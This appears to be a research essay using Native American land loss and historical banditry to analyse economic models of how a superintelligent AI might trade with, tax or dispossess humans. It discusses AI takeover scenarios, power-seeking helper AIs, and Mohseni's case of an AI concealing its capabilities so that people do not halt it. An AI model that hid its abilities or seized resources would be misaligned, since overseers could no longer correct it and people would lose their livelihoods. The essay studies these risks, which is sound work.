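Epidemics weakened Native nations more than any army did. Native Americans had no inherited resistance to smallpox and measles, which Europeans had lived with for centuries. Kades cites an estimate that New England had about 70,000 Native inhabitants in 1600 and fewer than 12,000 75 years later. The colonists understood little about infection and mostly could not control it, but the deaths left fewer people to defend the land and disrupted the societies that survived. Incentives alone therefore cannot explain how the balance of power became so unequal.

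Even peaceful trade could be deadly. According to *The Political Economy of Indian Health and Disease in the Canadian Northwest*, infections that arrived through trade were the main cause of death from illness among First Nations there for 150 years. Economic models of exchange usually leave out such harms.

Settlers also made land less valuable to Native nations before buying it, by clearing forests, hunting heavily and letting their livestock compete with wild animals. Washington advised Congress in 1783 to let settlement advance, because he expected Native nations to retreat before it and become as ready to sell as the government was to buy. Congress later used land laws to attract settlers and keep their farms close together, which in Kades's account spread disease and drove away game more quickly. In the table, this is the case where the land's value to the nation falls to 40 and the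 lowest price it would accept drops below zero, so the weaker party can lose almost everything without a broken contract or a battle.

### Evidence about AI

Some of these relationships stayed peaceful for generations. The historian Richard White, whom Kades cites, found that Native nations and Europeans around the Great Lakes accommodated each other as long as neither could get its way by force. The arrangement broke down when the Americans no longer needed Native consent. The early peace is therefore better evidence about how humans and AIs would get along if they were roughly equal in strength than if AIs were far more capable.

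Relations also depended on what the stronger side wanted. Kades suggests that the French had more peaceful relations with Native nations than the British did because French traders needed skilled trappers, while British farmers needed cleared land. By this reasoning, an AI that depended on human work would have more reason to keep the peace than one that mainly wanted land and energy.

People selling land also lack a form of leverage that producers have. In Leeson's study of African traders and bandits, the weaker side could refuse to produce goods that bandits might steal, but land can be seized whether or not its owners work.

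The United States kept buying Native land after it had become much stronger because war still brought heavy losses. One in twelve adult men in Plymouth Colony had died in a war with Native nations in the 1670s, and the US army suffered two disastrous defeats in the early 1790s. An AI might face far smaller losses. If the settlers in the table were certain to win without losses, they would pay nothing for the land. An AI system could also resemble settlers who could call on an army if its machines did the fighting and other parties suffered most of the retaliation. Increasing the losses from an attack would help most if they fell on whoever decided to attack.

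Competition among buyers might have protected Native nations selling land. Land companies and settlers were eager to buy, but in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from them. Kades argues that this rule kept prices low by preventing Americans from bidding against one another. AIs that bought from people could likewise keep prices down by acting together, as in the hamburger example.

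The case also counts against the idea that expropriation makes every owner fear being next. Most American land titles go back to a federal grant, often of land the government had acquired from a Native nation in the ways Kades describes. The new owners built farms and towns on it. Murtazashvili, a scholar at the University of Pittsburgh, calls this "a selective enforcement regime", in which some groups have secure property at the expense of people on reservations, who face a predatory state. Assadi's argument requires AIs to see the taking of human property as a threat to their own property, and most white landowners evidently did not see the taking of Native land that way.

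The comparison has limits because both sides were human. Native nations could learn how their opponents fought, adopt guns and horses, and form alliances across wide regions. The Sioux and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn as late as 1876. People might be unable to learn a superintelligence's methods. But even between humans, the United States had an advantage in knowledge because it had career negotiators and written records. Kades compares its position to that of a poker player who can see the other side's cards. An AI familiar with everything people have written could have a greater advantage.

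Shared humanity also meant that Native nations could find supporters among their opponents. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that settlers in their model use less violence and pay more for land when activists make resistance easier, and they mention the American veterans who joined the Standing Rock Sioux in protests against an oil pipeline. People facing a group of AIs could not count on similar support unless some of the AIs cared about them. However, people design AI systems and still own the land, power stations and computers those systems depend on, whereas Native nations had no say in the settlers' laws, numbers or aims.

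## Models in which a superintelligence restrains itself: Gans and Thompson

Native nations lost much of their safety once the United States no longer needed their consent. The economists Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, and Henry Thompson, of the University of Mississippi, have asked whether a superintelligence might hold back even when people were too weak to stop it. Both assume that the AI cares nothing for human welfare.

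### Gans on helpers that an AI cannot control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) models this story as a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents take whatever they want from weaker ones. Taking uses up no resources, and agents cannot gain strength by forming alliances. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it has everything in the only equilibrium.

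A new AI would not start out that strong, so Gans lets it use resources to gain power. Suppose that 100 people each own 10 units of resources, and that the AI must use 4 units to become stronger than the next person in order of strength. It then takes that person's 10 units, for a net gain of 6, and continues until it has taken everything. If the amount needed rose along the way and passed 10 units at the fiftieth person, the AI would stop there and leave the stronger half alone.

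Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. This puts the paperclip AI in the same position as its human makers. The specialist would want power instead of paperclips, would be stronger than the AI that switched it on, and would use every resource it could take to become stronger still. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on.

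The paperclip AI would still build research AIs, perhaps to find out how to make paperclips from wood. These research AIs have no power of their own, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from them, and they have the same reason it has to avoid building a power-seeking AI. Gans concludes that such AIs would get resources only through voluntary trade, and that their existence could not make people worse off.

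The result holds only if an AI cannot become more powerful while keeping its original goals. Gans calls this the fundamental assumption and leaves open whether it is true. If a single "integrated" AI could increase its own power and stay committed to paperclips, it would take everything, as in the earlier version of the model.

He also considers an AI that gives its helper the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. He replies that the helper could never be certain its job was finished, so it would avoid switching itself off and might go on gathering power in case it was needed again. People who design AIs today do face this difficulty, but a superintelligence might well be better than people at specifying goals.

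The AI could also have reason to switch on a helper it can't reliably control. Gans treats the helper's disloyalty as certain. Suppose instead that the AI can make 100 paperclips with what it has, 100,000 if a loyal helper seizes the world's resources, and none if the helper is disloyal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average will switch the helper on if the chance of loyalty is better than one in 1,000. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is cautious about losing what it already has, or one that is almost sure to lose control of the helper.

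Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, also argued that a capable AI has less incentive to improve itself than the classic arguments for AI risk assume. Gans published his paper in *AI & Society* in 2026. Thompson avoids the dispute by considering an AI strong enough to control any helpers it builds.

### Punishment and escape

Cowen had been asking for models of doom, and in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) he presented Thompson's paper as a contribution to that literature, while complaining that the pessimists were still "dropping the ball". Thompson, however, argues that even a hostile superintelligence would usually stop short of catastrophe. He works through four games in which people have a progressively weaker position.

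People own zinc, which the AI wants for its paperclips. In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. They might impose a fine, limit the AI's electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI prefers stealing to buying unless people will punish the theft.

The outcome therefore depends on whether people would carry out the threat. If the AI steals zinc worth 100, and recovering it and imposing the punishment would cost people only 30, the AI can expect them to act. If it steals zinc worth 20, they do better to accept the loss. Thompson compares this to ordinary crime, some of which societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would cost too much. An AI could therefore steal 20 at a time, unless people were willing to lose money on the first few punishments to gain a reputation for carrying out their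 threats.

In the second game, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People can move part of their production to one of these areas, and they leave for good if the local AI ever takes everything. Taking everything would give the AI its best single year, followed by many poor ones. An AI that is patient enough therefore prefers to "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls the resulting competition a "market for theft".

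Competition between AIs protects people only to the extent that they would be better off moving to a rival. Suppose that the neighbouring AI takes 20 of every 100 units people produce, and that they would lose the equivalent of another 15 by moving. The local AI can then take almost 35 without driving anyone away. People must also be able to leave, so Thompson has to assume that an AI too powerful for any government to control would not close its border. People who left could take their skills and some equipment, but not their land. If the AIs colluded, people would have nowhere better to go.

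### A lone AI that taxes

In the third game, the AI no longer has rivals, and people cannot punish it or escape from it. Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's theory of dictatorship to analyze this case.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, was puzzled by the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who controlled territory in the 1920s and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred Feng, who took from them continually, to bandits who robbed them and left. Olson argued that people who expect to lose everything to the next bandit have little reason to produce. A "stationary bandit" who keeps other thieves out and takes only part of what people make can collect more over time, because people keep working and investing.

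Olson calls this an "encompassing interest" in the territory. If a ruler collects a third of any increase in income, he gains from spending another dollar on, say, a road as long as that dollar raises total income by more than three dollars. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water.

Thompson's AI faces a similar choice. Let *S* be its gain from taking everything once, *T* the amount it could collect in tax each year, and *s* what it could still take each year after plundering people, when they produce less. With a discount factor of *δ*, the two policies are worth:

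taxing every year = *T* / (1 − *δ*)

plundering = *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that taxing is at least as good when *T* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*S* + *δs*, or:

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI must have a discount factor of at least 60 / 90, or about 0.67, to choose taxing over plundering. Taxing is worth 400 and plundering 190 at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.5 they are worth 80 and 110. The same condition applies to skimming in the second game, with *s* as the AI's yearly gain after people have fled.

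### How patient an AI would be

Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet the condition easily. It has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

But a ruler who could live for ever may still expect to lose power soon. Olson observes that dictators with an insecure hold on power often confiscate property, refuse to repay loans and debase the currency. Uncertainty about borders in wartime can have the same effect, even on a ruler who is sure of keeping some territory. Suppose the AI has a discount factor of 0.95 and a 30 per cent chance each year of losing its territory to a rival or a newer model. It then gives next year's income a weight of 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, just below what it needs to prefer taxing. Rival AIs could therefore endanger people by making their ruler impatient, even if they also give those people somewhere to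 flee.

Existing systems provide only weak evidence about how patient a superintelligence would be. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire about choosing between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Claude and Gemini had an estimated discount rate of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for a group of ordinary people. Under the questionnaire's usual formula, $100 in a year's time was worth about $63 today to the models and $17 to the people. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not choose consistently enough to fit normal theories of discounting. Hypothetical choices about small sums are also a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat a population it ruled.

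Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since these should have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would be more likely to plunder. In Saklakov's model, by contrast, greater patience makes an AI more willing to seize control. The two results are compatible, because Saklakov's AI is still under human control and Thompson's is already too strong to resist. A developer would want an AI to be short-sighted while humans control it but patient once it is too strong to resist, and might have to choose how patient to make it before knowing whether it will become that strong.

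### When machines replace the taxpayers

A patient AI prefers taxing people to plundering them only if *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that it collects more each year by taxing them than it would get after plundering them. Thompson assumes this throughout the second and third games. He argues from comparative advantage that the AI would rather leave zinc to people and use its computing power on harder problems, such as interstellar engineering.

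But an AI that took everything would also have the land, energy and equipment that people had been using, and could install its own machines there. Thompson does not calculate this case. The table below shows the results when *S* stays at 100, *T* stays at 40, and only the yearly gain after plunder changes.

| Yearly gain after plunder | Discount factor at which taxing is as good |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
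| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None below 1 |

If machines on the seized land yield 60 a year, an AI that takes everything gets 100 in the first year and 60 in every year after that, whereas taxing yields 40 a year. The AI therefore does better by taking everything, however patient it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything is worth 640 and taxing is worth 400.

Greater patience then makes matters worse. Suppose the AI must pay to install the machines before using them. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would pay up to 80 to replace people. This rises to 240 at 0.9 and 2,040 at 0.99, because a more patient AI puts more value on the extra 20 a year. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found something similar in a different model of conflict, where the parties lost more through conflict the more they valued the future.

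People could try to survive by paying a higher tax. If they produce 90 units a year and need 25 to stay alive, they could hand over up to 65, which is more than the machines would yield. The AI would then prefer taxing them if its discount factor were at least 0.875, but people would keep only what they need to stay alive. If the machines came to yield 70, even a tax of 65 would not save them.

Thompson writes that the very worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor escape, and that the AI is impatient. But a patient AI could also bring it about if people's land were worth more without them. Threatening to leave would not deter such an AI either, because it could put machines wherever people moved out.

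The value of *s* would probably rise as AI improved. An AI might therefore tax people peacefully for decades, then dispossess them once it had better machines. The threshold of 0.67 applies only while replacing people would be a bad investment, and a growing capability gap would tend to end that period.

### Payment in advance

In the last game, the AI has a single opportunity to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have uncertain claims on the same population. It cannot count on future taxes, so it has no encompassing interest that would lead it to hold back. But people can still decline to produce more than they need for themselves, and the AI cannot steal zinc they have not produced.

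Thompson takes this idea from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which is based on the reports of about 20 European travellers in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland to obtain ivory, rubber and beeswax for export from the Angolan coast. They were often better armed than the villages they visited, and they could choose weak targets and retreat to the coast, where villagers were unlikely to follow.

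Villagers kept few of these goods in stock. Caravans paid them in advance, often with cloth, tobacco or alcohol, and might then wait months or years for delivery. Until the villagers had tapped the rubber and hunted the elephants, a raid would bring in very little. A caravan that had paid also needed its debtors alive and had reason to protect them from other caravans. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying nearly $4 million of legal exports a year through Angola alone.

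In Thompson's version, people first decide whether to produce a surplus. If they do, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI can steal what they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will deliver later. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the waiting time is at least *I* / *E*, where *E* is its gain from the trade and *I* is its gain from ignoring people and doing something else. If the trade is worth 50 and the alternative 40, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise come back and take what they have.

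Whether the AI pays in the advance-payment game depends on an assumption that Thompson reverses from the tax game. In the tax game, the AI gains more by robbing impoverished people than by trading with them. In the advance-payment game, he assumes it gains less by robbing them, reasoning that the effort of stealing so little would be better spent elsewhere. That may be realistic for a few tonnes of zinc, but if the ranking from the tax game also applied here, the AI would never pay.

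Leeson's evidence also suggests that credit could protect goods that somebody still had to harvest, but it could not protect villagers from caravans that wanted slaves, because villagers could not make themselves unavailable. Credit agreements with producers rarely appear in records from the first half of the nineteenth century, and become common only after Angola prohibited the slave trade in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. Land cannot be made unavailable either, so an AI that wanted sunlight or building sites would not need to pay in advance.

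The form of payment also mattered. Villagers soon used up the cloth, tobacco and alcohol, so the caravans could not return and take the goods back. Similarly, people dealing with an AI might be safer accepting medical treatment than money or machines.

The caravans also went home. Leeson points out that they restrained themselves from plunder by trading on credit because this took fewer resources than setting up a government over the villages. A superintelligence might find it easy to stay, watch people closely and force them to produce, in which case refusing to work would no longer protect them.

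### Slavery and the indifferent AI

Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people and thinks his reasoning would still apply. The AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract from its captives over the long run. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty", but this protection would not extend to cruelty that made them produce more.

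Captives are also worth keeping only if they produce more than they cost. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to take slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to cover the cost of guarding them. Suppose a captive produces 30 units for an AI and costs it 20 to feed and 5 to guard. The AI gains 5 by keeping that person alive. If the land and energy that supply the food become worth 30 in another use, it loses 5 instead. This is the same problem as the machines on seized land, and education would solve it only if people could learn to produce more than the AI could by using that land and energy for something else.

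Thompson also considers an AI that is indifferent to human possessions because it can supply all its own needs. It would have little reason to steal, but its factories might poison the air or water. He suggests that people could bribe it to pollute less, and they would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. This follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument that those who cause harm and those who suffer it can reach a bargain if negotiating is cheap enough.

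People may be willing to pay an AI to stop polluting but have nothing it wants. If pollution saves the AI 50 and costs people 1,000, both sides would gain from a payment between those amounts. But a self-sufficient AI may value everything people can offer at less than 50. If they did have something worth 50 to it, the AI would no longer be indifferent to their possessions, and might prefer to take that thing than trade for it.

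### The terms of survival

If an AI taxed people, they would survive on terms that suited the AI. As a rough illustration, suppose that people would produce 100 units without any tax, and that output falls by one unit for every percentage point of tax. The AI collects the most at a rate of 50 per cent, when people produce 50 units and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax. Olson thinks that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all the tax they could.

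A more capable ruler might take even more. Human rulers have to hold back partly because high tax rates discourage work. An AI that knew how much each person could produce might instead demand a fixed amount from them and let them keep anything beyond it. Someone who could produce 100 and needed 30 to live might owe 70 and still have a strong incentive to work hard. Olson credits Stalin with a system of hidden taxes that varied in a similar way, and says it let Soviet-type governments take a larger share of output for their own purposes than any others had.

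Thompson hopes that the AI would limit itself, perhaps with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who felt secure would produce more. Olson is less hopeful about such promises because an absolute ruler can overrule any judge, so subjects can never be certain that the ruler will keep them. Olson knew of no long line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

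The AI might also want something other than revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Cowen objected that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power. He added that a settled ruler has more to lose than a roving bandit, and may resist reform for fear that a richer, freer population would overthrow him. A superintelligence could similarly fear that people would become wealthy enough to build a rival AI, and might accept less tax revenue to keep them poor.

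## Bargaining across a capability gap: Mohseni's model

Thompson's AI would leave the people it taxed alive, but they might be poorer than if nobody had built it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when that would happen. Biologists call a relationship mutualism if both partners do better than they would without each other. By that standard, people must end up better off than they were before AI. Most economic arguments for peace support only a weaker conclusion.

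Those arguments usually compare a settlement with a fight. A shopkeeper who expects to lose $1,000 a month to robbery may agree to pay a gang $600 a month instead, and the gang may prefer the steady income. Both gain compared with robbery, but the shopkeeper is still $600 a month worse off than before the gang arrived. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a bargain, which is called its disagreement point. When the stronger side can do harm, the weaker side's disagreement point may be well below where it started.

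### The terms of the model

People and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and AI technology raises the productivity of resources in human hands from 1 to *s*. In the calculations, people's payoff is:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

Each extra unit of resources helps less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their payoff, the pre-AI baseline, was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to match that baseline.

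The AI has a goal of its own, such as making paperclips. Six other quantities describe the relationship:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *κ* | Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves with one unit of resources |
| *θ* | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help |
| *γ* | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
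| *δ* | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, from sources such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself |
| *α* | Care: the weight the AI gives to people's payoff, with the rest going to its own goal |

The AI is fully productive only if people get enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. This minimum, the upkeep share, is 0.03 in the examples here. The AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*) if people get at least that much, and only *θ* times as much if they get less.

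### What an uncaring AI will concede

An AI that is 95 per cent independent, does not care about people and has nothing to fear from them would produce 0.95*κ* alone with all the resources. With human help it would get *κ*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share it concedes to people, and this is more only if *x* is below 0.05. The AI will therefore concede at most 0.05, but people need 0.1. A share of 0.05 would leave them as well off as they would have been before AI with half of what they had.

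Capability has no effect on this limit. An AI with a capability of 1 compares 0.95 with 1 − *x*, and an AI with a capability of 1,000 compares 950 with 1,000(1 − *x*). Both stop at 0.05. Provided the upkeep share is smaller than the share people need, an uncaring AI and people can both gain only when:

*θ* < 1 − the share people need

In the example, that means the AI must be less than 90 per cent independent. If AI made human resources 25 times as productive, people would need only 0.04, and trade could benefit both sides until the AI was 96 per cent independent. But once the AI is completely independent, no increase in productivity is enough, because everything it leaves to people reduces its own output.

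A more capable AI will probably need people less, but Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it. AI's dependence on people would end if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. It could continue if new kinds of human work kept appearing. Biology offers a precedent for dependence ending. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the structure that supplies energy in most complex cells, after acquiring a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary.

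This quantifies the weakness in the argument from comparative advantage. If people can save the AI any effort, its independence is below 100 per cent and some trade is worthwhile. But to keep their old standard of living, people must contribute more than the share of the AI's potential output that they need, which is a tenth in the example.

Competition among AIs is similarly limited, because it can raise people's share only as far as the value their help adds. Suppose several AIs bid to work with people, who can work with only one of them. The winner reaches full output, while the losers stay at 95 per cent of it. Each AI will raise its bid until winning is no better than losing, which happens when it offers people a share of 0.05. If the AIs could reach only 60 per cent of full output without people, they would bid up to 0.4, so people would gain a great deal from competition at that stage.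 Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

People can also gain leverage from the ability to cause damage, which raises the most an AI will concede from 1 − *θ* to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. If the AI could produce 1,000 units and people could destroy 60 of them when it refused to bargain, *γ* would be 0.06 and the limit would rise to 0.11, just above what people need. If the AI became ten times as capable and people could still destroy only 60 units, *γ* would fall to 0.006 and the limit to 0.056, so capability does matter for this kind of leverage. An AI that concedes more than 0.05 only to avoid damage would be better off if people did not exist. The relationship is then no longer mutualism, although that might not matter to people.

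### The division of the gains

Even when a bargain could leave both sides better off, people may not get it. The model uses a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash, in which the agreement maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Mohseni weights those gains by bargaining power. The table applies the model to an AI that is only 50 per cent independent and would concede up to half of all resources if it had to. If bargaining fails, people lose half their pre-AI payoff.

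| AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff (baseline 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Close to 1 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the AI pays people just enough that they would gain nothing by refusing. It needs them as much as it does in the first row, but their payoff has halved.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A bargain that benefited both sides without any care existed in 62.3 per cent of cases, but the two sides reached one in only 36.8 per cent, because of the AI's bargaining power. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In a separate illustration, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, along with the harm people would suffer in a conflict. People fall below the baseline when the AI is about 34 per cent independent, although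 a share that would benefit both sides exists until it is about 67 per cent independent.

Competition among people makes their position worse. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut each other until the supplier gets no more than its disagreement point. A group has leverage if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one calculation, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls computing and its supply chain. The elite stays above the baseline without any care from the AI until the AI is about 92 per cent independent. Everyone else needs a care weight of 0.81 to stay above the baseline when the AI is only 50 per cent independent.

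That gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that ordinary people have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they had as much bargaining power as the elite and as little to lose, they would need no care at that point either. Proposals to control AI through its chips may therefore preserve human leverage without protecting most humans.

### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people cannot damage it, only care can keep them above the baseline. Leaving people the share they need costs the AI *κ* × 0.1 of goal output and gives people a payoff of 0.632. The AI gives weight 1 − *α* to the first and *α* to the second, so it benefits from the arrangement only if:

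*α* × 0.632 > (1 − *α*) × 0.1*κ*

Rearranging gives the least care that could be enough under any method of bargaining:

*α* > 0.1*κ* / (0.1*κ* + 0.632)

An AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs to care somewhat more. It can choose the share it likes best, so people reach the baseline only if the AI wants to give them even the last bit of resources needed to get there.

| Capability *κ* | Least care under any bargain | Care needed when the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
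|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

These figures are not engineering targets because, as Mohseni points out, a care weight has meaning only relative to the units used to measure the two payoffs. Multiplying people's payoff by 100, which changes only the units, would lower the required care weight at a capability of 1,000 from 0.994 to 0.613. In any fixed units, however, the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows.

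This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people at the baseline. More resources help with almost any open-ended goal, which partly supports the premise. The rest is an assumption about how the value of those resources grows with capability.

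If the value of the AI's goal did not grow with capability, the minimum care weight in the example would stay at about 0.14. Across Mohseni's parameter combinations, the required care weight was between 0.9 and 0.9999 in about 42 per cent of cases when that value grew with capability, and in none when it did not. The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect is therefore much less secure than the claim that trade alone will eventually fail.

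An AI's care counts for less if it is partly directed at the wrong thing. Developers can only train an AI on something they can measure, such as people's reported satisfaction, which may only partly track how well off people are. Suppose an AI with a capability of 1,000 has a care weight of 0.995, just enough to meet the minimum, but only half of what it cares about is people's real payoff. By Mohseni's formula, it then behaves like an AI with a care weight of 0.990, which is below the minimum.

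People might try to stop development before they lose their leverage. Besides overcoming the commitment problem that Fearon described, they would have to know how capable the AI had become. Mohseni considers AIs that people would halt if they knew the AIs were highly capable. Such an AI gains by hiding its ability if the cost of concealment is less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and tests detect concealment 30 per cent of the time, the AI will hide its ability at any cost below 70.

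An aligned AI has the same incentive if it values continuing, so concealment would not be evidence of bad intentions. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because otherwise people would halt every AI that appeared weak. Mohseni concludes that people should not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

Moderate care can even make people more likely to halt development. In a two-period example with an AI that did not care about people, they halted in 65 per cent of the later situations even though both sides could have done better by continuing. With a care weight of 0.8, this rose to 86 per cent, because the more caring AI gave people a better bargain in the first period and they had more to lose by going on. They never halted once the weight reached 0.998.

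### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that doesn't need people may also have no reason to bother them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends legal rights for AIs on grounds similar to Salib and Goldstein's. In the comments, Barnett argued that as people lose influence, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

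One objection is that people clear forests without any hostility to the animals that live there. Barnett gave three reasons to expect AIs to treat humans better than that. Humans can negotiate and make agreements, which makes them easier to accommodate. AIs that expect to become obsolete may want a rule that protects less capable agents, much as Assadi argues. And people may enhance their own abilities, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. However, the ability to negotiate makes a bargain possible without affecting its terms, and enhancement would help only the people who could keep up with AIs.

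Mohseni accepts that if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails, so *δ* is zero and they keep their old standard of living. Mutualism has ended, since the AI gains nothing from people, but nobody has been hurt. People become worse off only if *δ* is positive, which could happen without violence if AIs outbid people for land and energy, as Noah Smith warned. So the disagreement depends on whether AIs will want those resources. Hunter-gatherers are a poor guide here, because many lost their land to people who wanted it.

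Steven Byrnes, who disagreed with Barnett in the same discussion, thought a bargain could leave people with something far worse than an unfair price. As AIs grew stronger and people had less to offer, the settlement both sides preferred to war might be that people did not resist and AIs killed them painlessly. Barnett replied that even extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much value. He thought people could still secure something like a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

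Barnett's reply is incomplete because, as Mohseni's model shows, a larger total does not guarantee anyone more than their disagreement point. Barnett also needs a reason why AIs would share the additional value or leave people's existing resources alone. But people could fall below the pre-AI baseline without going extinct. In the table on bargaining power, people with the worst terms still have half their old payoff. The model does not specify a payoff below which people starve, and a person could lose a fifth of today's living standard and still live better than most of their ancestors. Mohseni's results therefore fall well short of the catastrophe Cowen asked about, unless *δ* is close to 1 and people would be left with almost nothing.

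### Growth and law

Another reply is that economic growth will reduce the share of resources needed to satisfy people. Mohseni agrees that growth could greatly reduce the care required. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, people would need only a thousandth of all resources when that capability reached 1,000. The AI would give up the same amount of goal output as before, and the minimum care would stay at 0.61 however capable it became.

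But an AI that didn't care about people would still prefer to keep that thousandth, as Yudkowsky argued with Arnault's $77. Mohseni adds that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce how much they need only up to a point. The reply is much stronger if the AI's goal has diminishing returns. An AI that already has 99.9 per cent of everything might have very little use for the rest, and then even slight concern for people would be enough for it to leave them the rest.

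Some care may be necessary even then, because people may want to be able to correct the AI as well as to live comfortably. Let *c* be the weight that people give to this control, *ρ* the chance that they use it to correct the AI, and *g* the value, at most 1, of what the AI achieves under the agreement. Mohseni assumes that no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will then leave people above their baseline only if:

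*α* ≥ *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*)

If *c* is 0.5 and *g* is 1, the AI needs a care weight of 0.17 when people would correct it 10% of the time, and 0.64 when they would correct it 90% of the time. The AI loses more by accepting oversight that works better. The required weight does not grow with capability, so it is easier to meet than the requirement in the table above.

The remaining reply is that law could protect people. If AI stays a tool, Mohseni observes, people would be bargaining with whoever controls it, and the issue becomes whether the controller cares about everyone else. If AIs are independent parties, the trade that keeps the peace in Salib and Goldstein's proposal loses its value to them as they stop needing people. For the law to hold after that, something would have to enforce it. Mohseni thinks this must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about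 people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

This leaves out the enforcer Hanson and Assadi rely on, an AI that punishes theft from people because it fears for its own property, even if it doesn't care about people. In Mohseni's terms, its punishment would raise *γ*. A fully independent AI could still leave people their 0.1 share if it would lose more than a tenth of what it could produce by taking that share. This loss might keep pace with the AI's capability because the enforcers would be improving too, whereas the damage people could do by themselves might not. But the enforcers must be strong enough to punish the offender, and they would not be if one AI had moved far ahead of them.

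### Whether one AI would outrun the rest

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in 2008. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else.

Yudkowsky argued that people accumulate science and tools, but these have hardly changed the brain that produces them. An AI that could rewrite its own design would feed each improvement back into the process that made it. He expected a threshold below which the AI would be too weak to improve itself much and above which growth would be explosive. He also pointed out that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, so a fairly small change in design and size can make an enormous difference in ability.

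Hanson replied with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and an early system of linked documents. In the 1960s Engelbart planned to use computer tools to make better computer tools, and he understood their potential long before most people did. But his team never came close to dominating anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought useful tools required thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison between a mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting.

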